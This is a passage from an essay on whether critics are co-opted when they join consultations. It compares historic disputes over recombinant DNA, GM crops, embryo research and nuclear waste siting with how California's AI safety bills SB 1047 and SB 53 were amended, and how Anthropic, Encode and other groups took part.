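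S4 also faces a theoretical objection. Holdo argues that co-optation may often be a poor strategy even for powerful people who care only about keeping their power, depending on whether they need legitimacy to reach their goals. Holdo notes elsewhere that policymakers usually set up participatory schemes because they want legitimacy. A critic whom everyone regards as a mouthpiece can't provide much of it. A company that needs public trust for years therefore has a reason to leave its advisers free to disagree and to let them win sometimes. This reason is weaker if the company only needs to get through one product launch, or if few people are paying attention.

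### The cost of refusing

Critics who refuse every invitation avoid being used, but they give up information. An adviser may learn of a risky plan months before the public does, or find out which safety tests a company skips. This information is most useful if the adviser is free to publish a warning or take it to a regulator, but access may depend on agreeing to do neither.

Critics who refuse to talk to an AI company can also leave its safety team without outside support. The team may need that support against colleagues who want to launch sooner, much as France's ecology ministry needed it against the economy ministry. Outside pressure can still help the team, but protesters who don't know what the team is asking for may campaign for something else.

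Industry will attend whether or not its critics do, as it did when American officials were drafting their rules on toxic air pollutants. Taylor and colleagues' finding about early reports suggests that critics lose the most by boycotting at the beginning, when officials are still looking for outside evidence. They may lose less by staying away once a formal consultation opens. Refusing to attend is still sometimes the better choice, since an organiser can't claim the support of a group that publicly refused to come, and a well-known group's refusal may embarrass the organiser into offering better terms.

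As Betz explains, Selznick described a similar dilemma in his later work on Communist parties. A party that kept to itself had no influence over other organisations, but one that worked inside them risked its members putting those organisations' interests first. Critics of AI companies can reduce the risk of being co-opted in this way by agreeing terms before they join. They can ask for the right to publish their advice, add questions to the agenda and keep campaigning, and for written reasons when the company rejects a recommendation. If a company refuses all of these, that suggests it wants the legitimacy of consulting critics more than their advice.

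Critics can also divide the work, with some groups advising while others protest. The protests keep up the pressure that, according to S4, engagement relieves, and they may make the advisers' requests look moderate. But a company can then deal only with the group that asks for least and present the others as extremists. This is harder if the groups have agreed beforehand on the smallest change they would all accept.

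## Earlier technologies: genetic engineering, GM crops, embryo research and nuclear waste

Critics can insist on terms only when the other side needs something from them, such as their votes, their consent or a site on their land. Critics had very different amounts of this bargaining power in four earlier disputes, over genetic engineering, genetically modified (GM) crops, research on human embryos and the burial of nuclear waste. These disputes began decades ago, so we can see what critics won at the time and how long the results lasted.

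### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend the most worrying experiments, and researchers complied. About 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on that principle.

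Researchers had therefore changed their conduct before any authority wrote a rule. But they were setting limits on their own work, and nobody at Asilomar represented people living near the laboratories.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a say the next year, when Harvard University planned a special laboratory for this research. The city council held two crowded hearings, and on 7 July 1976 it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by critics of the research. The council also set up a review board of local residents who had never done biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury,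 according to Cambridge Day.

The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and a few further restrictions. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days but got 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). In February 1977 the council made the board's recommendations law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). By then the moratorium had lasted about seven months according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, or nine according to the same newspaper's *Town-Gown Relations*.

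Harvard's federally funded scientists would have had to follow the NIH guidelines anyway, so the city added only the delay, the extra restrictions and the force of law. The force of law probably mattered most, because it extended the rules to people working without federal money. The effect on risk was probably small. With experience, most researchers concluded that the early fears had been exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Nobody could have known that in 1976, so the city's caution may still have been reasonable.

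The residents' board only gave advice, but the council it advised had shown that it would stop the work, so the scientists had to convince people who might say no. Cambridge Day attributes their success to a more polished argument and to the existing data, which favoured them. This looks more like honest persuasion than co-optation, since the board's members had no position at Harvard to protect. The scientists did not win over the organised critics, and the Harvard biologist George Wald was still explaining his opposition on the night the board gave its verdict.

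Cambridge's oversight of recombinant DNA work continued after the fears that prompted it had faded. By December 1977 a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee had taken over, and Dahl's *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* describes former members of the review board advising it on how to monitor laboratories. Harvard pressed for federal control of the standards, which might have overridden the city's rules, but Congress never passed such a law. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, and the city still requires permits for recombinant DNA work.

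### GM crops and "GM Nation?"

Britain held a much larger discussion about GM crops but gave it much less power. In the summer of 2003 the government sponsored "GM Nation?", a public debate on whether farmers should grow the crops commercially. Over about six weeks, the debate included more than 600 meetings and drew some 37,000 completed questionnaires. Its official purpose was to inform the government about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level" (quoted in Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*). The government promised to take lay views into account alongside those of its experts (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*), but ministers kept the decision.

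The debate's organisers reported in September 2003 that participants were generally uneasy about GM, that few wanted the crops grown soon, and that many distrusted both the government and multinational companies. Participants' attitudes tended to harden as they learned more. In a press release reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003), the environmental group Friends of the Earth called on the government to rule out commercial growing.

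Anyone could come to a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and a parliamentary committee concluded in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) that the debate had failed to reach beyond a self-selecting group who already held views about GM. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". Important evidence, including the results of field trials, also came out too late for participants to use.

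The organisers had foreseen part of this problem, so they also convened ten discussion groups, which each met twice, as a comparison with the people who chose to attend meetings, according to The Open University's teaching material on the debate. The official evaluators added a better check by commissioning a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to match the British population, as soon as the debate ended. Their later paper, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), describes the problems they faced in evaluating the debate.

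FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts opposition to GM food in that survey at 36 per cent, whereas in more than half of the debate's questionnaires, people had said that GM crops should never be grown in Britain. The gap is only a rough measure of the bias because the two questions differed. The survey didn't show that most people were enthusiastic about GM food either. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85 per cent thought people knew too little about the long-term effects on health, while 56 per cent agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries and 44 per cent that they could benefit the environment. It seems that the public was uneasy, as the debate had suggested, but that fewer people had made up their minds than its questionnaires implied.

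In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle, subject to conditions, and opposed the commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape.

The field trials explain this pattern better than the debate does. Over three years, researchers had compared wildlife in fields of GM and conventional crops. They found that the way farmers managed GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife, while GM maize was better for it. Ministers approved the maize and opposed the other two. If they had followed the debate, they would probably have refused or postponed all three.

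European law also limited what the debate could achieve. It required governments to judge each GM crop on evidence of harm to health or the environment, so British ministers couldn't lawfully refuse one just because the public disliked it. Several EU countries had been blocking new approvals since the late 1990s, which kept other GM crops out of British fields regardless of what Britain wanted.

Even earlier, by the end of 1999, Britain's main supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food under pressure from shoppers and campaigners. Food made from GM maize grown in 2004 would therefore have had few obvious buyers. Bayer abandoned its approved GM maize within weeks of its approval, complaining that the government's conditions would make it uneconomic. The debate may have made those conditions stricter, which is the most plausible way it had any influence.

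For the next two decades no farmer in Britain grew GM crops commercially, so critics got much of what they wanted in practice, though not in writing. It is less clear how much good this did. The trials supported the concern about wildlife for two of the crops, but the absence of approved GM food has probably prevented little or no illness. The restriction has also begun to loosen slightly, with a 2023 law easing the rules in England for gene-edited plants whose changes could also have come from ordinary breeding.

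### Embryo research and the 14-day rule

Embryo research raised a moral dispute that no safety measure could settle. Some people thought destroying a human embryo was always wrong, while others thought research on very early embryos could be justified because it might help patients. The question became urgent in 1978, when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. In 1982 the British government appointed an advisory committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, with members from medicine, law, theology and social work.

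In the Warnock committee's 1984 report, most members recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, but three opposed any embryo research. At about 14 days, the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells from which the body begins to take shape. After this point an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so some people regard this stage as the beginning of an individual.

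The committee could only advise, and Parliament nearly banned embryo research. In 1985 MPs voted by a large majority for a bill to outlaw it, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for regulated research, and Parliament adopted the 14-day limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The 1985 vote probably made researchers more willing to accept a strict legal limit and a licensing authority, because the alternative might have been a ban.

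The limit has lasted for 36 years, even though opponents still had to accept the destruction of embryos and scientists a date with no purely scientific justification. One likely reason is that for a long time it barely restricted research. Nobody knew how to keep embryos alive outside the body for more than about seven days, as Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*. The ethicist Anna Smajdor goes further in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), suggesting that the rule may always have been a symbol rather than a moral constraint, a way to show that some things were off limits "even if in practice it is impossible to do them anyway".

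The limit's simplicity also helped. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Warnock admitted that a different number might have served, but argued that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can enforce a day limit without deciding whether an embryo deserves respect, a test that would have reopened the moral argument with each experiment. Each side also had a reason to leave the subject alone. Opponents kept legal recognition of the embryo's "special status", a phrase from the Warnock report that Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* traces into the Act. Scientists kept their licences, which a new debate in Parliament could have put at risk.

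A change in technology has made it possible to compare these explanations. By 2016 researchers could keep embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and laboratories now destroy some at 14 days because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*. If the limit had survived only because it barely restricted research, we might expect researchers to have defied it or quickly got it repealed once that changed. Ten years later it is still in force. But the campaign to extend it grew as soon as it began to restrict experiments, as that explanation predicts.

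The campaign now has official support. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that in 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised extending the Dutch limit to 28 days. Britain's HFEA, the regulator that the 1990 Act created, backed the same limit in late 2024. It acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before going further. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Each research team would have to justify its own time limit, which the regulator would write into its licence. Britain's 14-day limit remains the law, and only Parliament can change it.

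The Nuffield Council's review included a public dialogue with 110 people at a citizens' summit. Norah Fogarty, who studies early development at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that this helped bring the public back into the conversation. Smajdor objected that participants learned about the promised medical benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from an extension. Her complaint resembles the one about the experts at the European citizens' panels. The review's recommendation also drew on ethical, scientific and regulatory evidence, not only on the summit.

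The text of the 14-day rule and researchers' conduct under it are clear, but judging whether the rule has reduced the risk of harm requires taking a side in the original dispute over embryo research. Someone who thinks a 15-day embryo deserves protection and a 13-day one does not can count every embryo destroyed at the limit as harm avoided. Someone who objects to all embryo research will see a law that has licensed harm since 1990. Someone who gives an early embryo little moral weight may see only delayed research on miscarriage.

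### Where to bury nuclear waste

Used nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that have it plan to bury it deep underground. This benefits the whole country, but some community has to live near the repository. Some governments have chosen a site and then tried to overcome local resistance, while others have looked for a community that would agree to host it.

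A 1982 US law promised a scientific search for two nuclear waste sites and set up a process for consulting affected states, tribes and local communities, according to a congressional memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). In 1987 Congress cut the search short and singled out Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law allowed the state to object, but it also allowed Congress to override the objection, which Congress did when Nevada objected in 2002.

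Nevada's politicians kept fighting, and the Obama administration announced in 2010 that it would abandon the project. A court later ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review. In 2015 that review concluded that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect public health for a million years. The government would still have to resolve about 300 objections before a final decision, and Congress has not funded that work.

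More than 99,000 tons of used commercial fuel therefore remain at 75 sites in 33 states. The federal government had promised to start taking the fuel by 1998. It has paid $12.2 billion for failing to do so and may owe another $44 billion. The same memo describes the current storage as safe, so the failure has not obviously caused immediate danger, but it has left the long-term risk without a permanent solution.

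American nuclear waste policy has moved towards consent. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House asked Congress to let the Department of Energy work with willing states. By September the department had signed memorandums with six states that might host campuses for nuclear fuel and waste, though these only commit them to keep exploring the idea. Nevada's senators introduced a bill in August to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, as Portuondo (2026) reports in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*.

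Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site also began badly, and local protests halted it in 1985. Staff of SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, told visiting British advisers that it had to learn that "you can't just turn up with a digger", however good the rock, according to the advisers' account in *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (nuclear-news, 2026). In 1992 SKB wrote to every Swedish municipality, and eight expressed an interest. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, voted no in local referendums after preliminary studies, and SKB accepted both results.

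From 1995 SKB shifted its focus to places that already had nuclear facilities, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007). In 2009 it chose Forsmark, beside a nuclear power station in the municipality of Östhammar. The municipality had a veto, although Swedish law lets the national government override it in exceptional circumstances. Östhammar's council agreed in 2020, and the government issued a permit in January 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant* (2022). Construction began in 2025. SKB expects the repository to be ready for waste in the 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction of Sweden's used fuel repository begins*.

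Finland has gone further. It screened the whole country, studied four sites in detail and found all four suitable, so it could choose between them partly on local acceptance. The host municipality had real power because it could refuse. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had the Olkiluoto nuclear power station, voted 20–7 in favour. Its representatives had spent two years negotiating with the industry in a working party that met 21 times. The process had limited openness, since researchers could not see the minutes until after a court ruling in 2006.

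On 23 October 2026 World Nuclear News reported in *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* that the Finnish government had granted the repository an operating licence, the first in the world for used fuel. Posiva, the company that built it, still has to complete tests and pass a final inspection, and it has given no starting date. Burial should continue until the 2120s. Finland has changed its written rules and much of its practice, but it has yet to bury any waste under the licence.

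### Was it the veto?

The power to refuse may explain the contrast. The New York Times reported in 2017 that experts attributed Finland's success partly to the promise of a veto for every community under consideration. A community with a veto has less reason to fight a study of its land, because agreeing to the study does not commit it to hosting the repository. The developer also has to offer terms the community will accept.

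But Eurajoki and Östhammar also both had nuclear plants already. In a presentation on Eurajoki's decision, Jalonen (2014) cited residents' familiarity with nuclear facilities, the trust those facilities had earned, and the prospect of jobs. He also noted that the Green Party had never existed there. The two Swedish municipalities that voted no had no nuclear plants. A veto may therefore work mainly by letting reluctant places drop out until only those with substantial nuclear facilities remain, which *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance* calls "nuclear oases". The article also stresses trust, transparency and voluntary participation.

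Kari's (2020) thesis on Eurajoki found that economic need and familiarity with nuclear power did not fully explain residents' acceptance. Residents also considered their relationship with the company and what the project would do for the community's well-being. Confidence in national institutions may also matter. Posiva's chief executive credited Finland's stable society and predictable conditions, though he would have been unlikely to credit weak opposition even if it had played a part.

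Differences in government also complicate the comparison, because the result can depend on who counts as the affected community. The Nordic vetoes belonged to municipalities, while the most effective opposition to Yucca Mountain came from the state of Nevada. Nye County, where the mountain stands, was much more favourable. If American law had given the final say to the county alone, the project might have gone ahead over the objections of most Nevadans.

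A national legislature can take back a veto it has given to local communities. In June 2026 Sweden's parliament voted, by the narrowest possible margin, to abolish municipalities' right to veto uranium mines, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *Kommunernas uranveto skrotas*. That right was separate from their veto over nuclear waste.

### Discussion without power, and power without much discussion

| Dispute | Who was heard | Who could refuse | Position in late 2026 |
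|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Scientists and critics, before a board of residents | City council | Local oversight continues |
| GM crops, Britain | Tens of thousands of mostly self-selected people | Ministers, within EU law; retailers and shoppers in practice | Rules relaxed in England for some gene-edited plants |
| Embryo research, Britain | An expert committee, then campaigners on both sides | Parliament | 14-day limit in force; advisers favour 28 or 30 days |
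| Nuclear waste, United States | State, tribes and local communities | Nevada, unless Congress overrode it | No repository; search for willing states |
| Nuclear waste, Finland and Sweden | Candidate municipalities | Host municipality | Finland licensed but not yet operating; Sweden building |

In these cases, the amount of discussion was a poor guide to its effect on decisions. "GM Nation?" involved by far the most people, but the evidence that it changed a decision is the weakest. A small board in Cambridge helped produce a lasting ordinance because a council that could halt the research was waiting for its advice. Sweden consulted the public about both safety research and the choice of site, while Finland left the research to experts, and both obtained local consent. This fits the finding from environmental policy that delegated power predicts stronger decisions more reliably than communication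 does.

The power to refuse a technology does not guarantee safety, however. Opponents in Nevada eventually stopped the Yucca Mountain repository, and the nuclear waste still has no permanent disposal site. Storing the waste may or may not be safer than burying it at Yucca Mountain, depending on how one weighs the site's long-term risks against those of continued storage. British shoppers and supermarkets also kept out GM food, whether or not it was dangerous.

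The cases also offer some support for S2, the sceptics' premise that decision-makers accept only changes that place little burden on them. Cambridge's researchers accepted guidelines that most of them already had to follow, and Britain's embryo researchers accepted a limit they could not reach. Nuclear waste in the Nordic countries is the clearest exception. SKB gave up sites after local votes and spent decades looking for consent, because protests had already shown that proceeding without it might be even more difficult. That suggests a weaker version of S2, in which decision-makers will also accept a burdensome change when refusing it looks more burdensome.

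Four well-known disputes cannot prove that a power to refuse caused the outcomes. They are famous partly because they ended in a striking compromise or failure, and they differ in country, period and kind of harm. A stronger test would start with every attempt to site a nuclear waste repository, including those in places that dropped out early, and compare communities that could refuse with similar ones that could not.

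## Critics in the making of AI law

The residents of Eurajoki could refuse a nuclear waste repository, so the industry had to bargain with them. Critics of AI development have no such power over AI models, and some have asked legislatures to create it. In California they helped write a bill that would have banned companies from training models posing an unreasonable risk. The law California passed about a year and a half later contains no such ban.

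Both bills went through many public drafts, which makes them a good test of premises S2 and E2. If S2 is right, lawmakers should have kept only the demands they could easily accept. If E2 is right, the critics' information or blocking power should have changed the law. In California, though, the usual roles were reversed: critics proposed the text and companies reacted to it, so comparing drafts mostly shows what the companies managed to remove. It also can't measure what may be the critics' biggest effect, which is that there was a bill at all.

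### SB 1047, from first draft to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The groups promoting the bill, known in Sacramento as its sponsors, included the youth-led group Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

The first draft of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any developer was then known to have used. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. A developer that couldn't rule this out had to protect the model against theft, write a detailed safety protocol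 and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of such harm still remained.

The developer would report to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that claimed its model was safe would have to certify this under penalty of perjury.

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, but opposition grew over the summer as the bill moved to the other house, the Assembly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between early June and late August alone. The final version replaced the ban on training with a ban on using or releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

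The largest package of changes came in August. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks went to an existing state agency. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause catastrophe. They also had to specify their tests before releasing a model rather than before training it.

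The change to fines probably mattered most. The state could now fine a company only if its violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its safety tests but caused neither would not be fined, although a court could still order it to stop if the danger was serious enough.

Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Because there was no agency to receive the safety protocols and audit reports, developers had to publish redacted versions and give the state's attorney general the full ones on request. Auditors faced binding rules and could be fined for knowingly misleading the public about a company. The first draft mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate", but AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* describes the later bill as requiring them every year.

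The record of who asked for the August changes is fairly good. Anthropic had written to legislators in July asking them to drop the new agency and to punish companies for actual catastrophes, not for lapses beforehand. The amendments met the first request and much of the second. Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, as Zeff (2024) reported in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. He also said the amendments did not include everything everyone had requested, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

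Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The final Senate vote was 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

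In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later also covers only very large models, so this objection can't have been decisive. Industry's objections to the burden more likely explain the veto. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) gives the burden on the state's AI industry as his reason, and 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to the bill.

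### The expert group and SB 53

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that a group of leading AI researchers would advise the state on how to regulate the most advanced models. Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025, before the group had published its report. According to a California Senate analysis, the bill at first only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers.

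In June the experts recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, including outside audits and protection for whistleblowers who were not employees. Wiener used their report to expand his bill, SB 53. By July it required large developers to publish their safety plans and, according to a California Assembly analysis, to report serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Developers also had to say when a model crossed a danger threshold and what they had done about it. That requirement came from the experts' report, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

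This is an unusual case of advice making a bill stricter. The experts had no vote, but the governor had chosen them, which made it awkward for him to reject their main ideas. The consultation's legitimacy helped critics press burdensome demands instead of protecting the governor from them.

SB 53 then lost several of its stricter provisions in amendments on 29 August and 5 September. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* compares the drafts and says talks on the changes involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Both houses passed the amended bill by large margins, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

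| Provision | What happened | Who wanted the change | What California requires now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk; ability to shut it down | In SB 1047; left out of SB 53 | Opponents of SB 1047 | Nothing comparable |
| New regulator | Dropped in August 2024 | Anthropic and others in industry | An emergency office receives reports; the attorney general enforces |
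| Safety plan | Kept, with less state access | The Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047's rules on redactions | Large developers publish a plan and follow it, but can redact trade secrets |
| Annual outside audits | In SB 1047; cut from SB 53 in September 2025 | Not disclosed; the governor's experts had recommended audits | None |
| Incident reports | Kept, narrowed | Not disclosed | Theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury |
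| Whistleblower protection | Kept, narrowed | AI companies, according to Encode | Covers employees responsible for managing the most serious risks |
| Maximum fine | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | Not disclosed | $1 million per violation |
| Definition of a mass-casualty event | Widened | An Assembly member had questioned the figure of 100 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 |
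| Risks from models used inside the company | Added in SB 53 | Not disclosed | Developers send the state confidential summaries |

The narrower rule on theft matters because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are all a thief needs to run it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of SB 53's sponsors, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can remove its safeguards with further training. The July draft would have required developers to tell the state about a theft while there was still time to respond. Under the final wording, they don't have to report one until somebody is hurt.

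The last row closes part of the gap left by laws that apply only at release. *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the September draft, summarises the main duties. The text of the bill exempts the incident reports and internal summaries from public-records requests, so officials may learn things that critics outside government never see.

Whistleblower protection narrowed a great deal during drafting. Earlier drafts covered all employees, contractors and board members, while the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. The San Francisco Public Press later concluded that the law protects most warnings only after harm has occurred. That seems too harsh, because the statute also protects a covered employee who has good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic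 risk, or that the company has violated the statute. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices the same danger does not get this protection.

A report may also lead to no action. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if no law was broken. The penalty for violating the whistleblower rules is $10,000, which is trivial for any company the law covers.

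### Who removed the audits?

The September changes are much harder to trace than those of August 2024. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall many details of the end-of-session rush. When reporters asked his staff who had requested individual edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The legislature released letters that companies and groups had sent to its committees, but withheld any direct correspondence with Wiener's office under a disclosure exemption.

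Wiener's communications director said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. This shows that both had access to him, but not whether either asked him to remove the audits. The governor's office also took part, and Wiener knew that Newsom had vetoed his last bill. He may have removed some provisions because he expected an objection, in which case nobody outside his office would find a letter asking him to remove them.

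The whistleblower clause is better documented, because a supporter of the bill explained it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He did not call the outcome a defeat. He argued that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against the companies, and said Encode had been looking for a balance.

Other supporters of the early draft were unhappy. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, was concerned by the narrower definition. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". Encode had helped negotiate the bill and had to decide whether a weaker law was better than another veto, while the disappointed groups could compare the final text with the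 draft they had endorsed. Their disagreement doesn't prove that Encode was co-opted, since someone with no place in the negotiations to lose could have accepted the same compromise.

### Amodei's account and the case against it

In December 2026, Amodei gave his account of the history of these negotiations in a long post replying to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong regulation in practice. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation of the post.

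Amodei writes that SB 1047 never had any chance of becoming law in its original form. Every large AI company hated it (Anthropic, he says, was not yet large), and he thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions, writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He believes this nearly worked. When the other companies still found the amended bill too strict, Anthropic refused to weaken it further, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the company's cautious support.

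He also blames some of Anthropic's critics. He argues that safety advocates pushed a bill that was too strong and let it become a partisan cause on social media, unintentionally helping build a lasting coalition against regulation, which shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. He describes SB 53 as a similar bargain. Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that fed into the bill, but Wiener had to compromise until another large company would at least stay neutral.

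In October, Calvin listed nine actions by Anthropic that he thought fit poorly with its claims about safety. The list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes the company's huge purchases of computing power, its decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and a leaked draft of a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor", but he accepted that the company had handled some of the other matters badly.

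Calvin's 2024 overview complicates the claim that Anthropic gutted the bill against its sponsors' wishes. He described the August amendments as the result of "productive conversations" and defended the amended bill as a way to keep advanced AI safe. This shows that the sponsors preferred the amended bill to no bill, but not that they liked every change, since they had reason to sound positive about a bill they still hoped to pass.

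The record partly supports Amodei's claim about SB 1047's chances. Newsom vetoed a bill considerably weaker than the original, so he would presumably have vetoed the original too. The legislature was a smaller obstacle than Amodei's account might suggest, since the Senate had passed an early version almost unanimously. The outcome depended on Newsom, and the drafts can't show whether he would have signed the bill if OpenAI or Google had become neutral.

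The amendments to SB 1047 gave away real protections and achieved nothing for that bill, but refusing to amend it would probably have achieved nothing either. The concessions could still have done harm by setting a lower starting point for the next bill, SB 53, which restored neither the separate regulator nor the penalty of perjury. But the first version of SB 53 was so modest that Wiener seems to have started again from what he thought Newsom would accept, and the experts' report then let him ask for more.

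Amodei's claim that overreach created the coalition against regulation is less convincing, because part of that coalition was already organising. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support political candidates based on their attitude to technology. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a political group that fought New York's AI safety bill and, according to Rolling Stone, also worked to weaken SB 53, even though SB 53 was a moderate bill. SB 1047 may still have drawn in opponents who would otherwise have stayed out, such as developers of open models who feared being held liable for what others did with their work.

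Events since SB 53 passed can also be read in more than one way. Amodei says that the law made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing an even stronger law in Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* fits this account, reporting that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The proposal would restore something like the audits that California lost.

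In New York, however, opponents of regulation used California's SB 53 as an upper limit on regulation. After lobbying by OpenAI and Leading the Future, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their entire bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. The bill's sponsors resisted and, according to the Public Press, kept stronger provisions on accountability. The compromise that gave some states something to build on therefore also gave lobbyists in New York a respectable alternative to a stricter law.

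Much of the dispute over SB 53 would be easier to settle if Anthropic published its stronger draft and the date it sent the draft to Wiener. Readers could then see whether the draft included audits and wider protection for whistleblowers. Without the draft, Amodei's account is detailed, firsthand testimony from someone whose company benefits if people believe it.

### The European code of practice

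The European Union had already passed its AI Act when critics and companies began to argue over a code of practice to go with it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) late in the Act's negotiation. The code is voluntary and gives companies detailed guidance on how to comply. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. Critics in Europe therefore already had a power to stop a model in law when the code was drafted, while critics in California had to win one during drafting.

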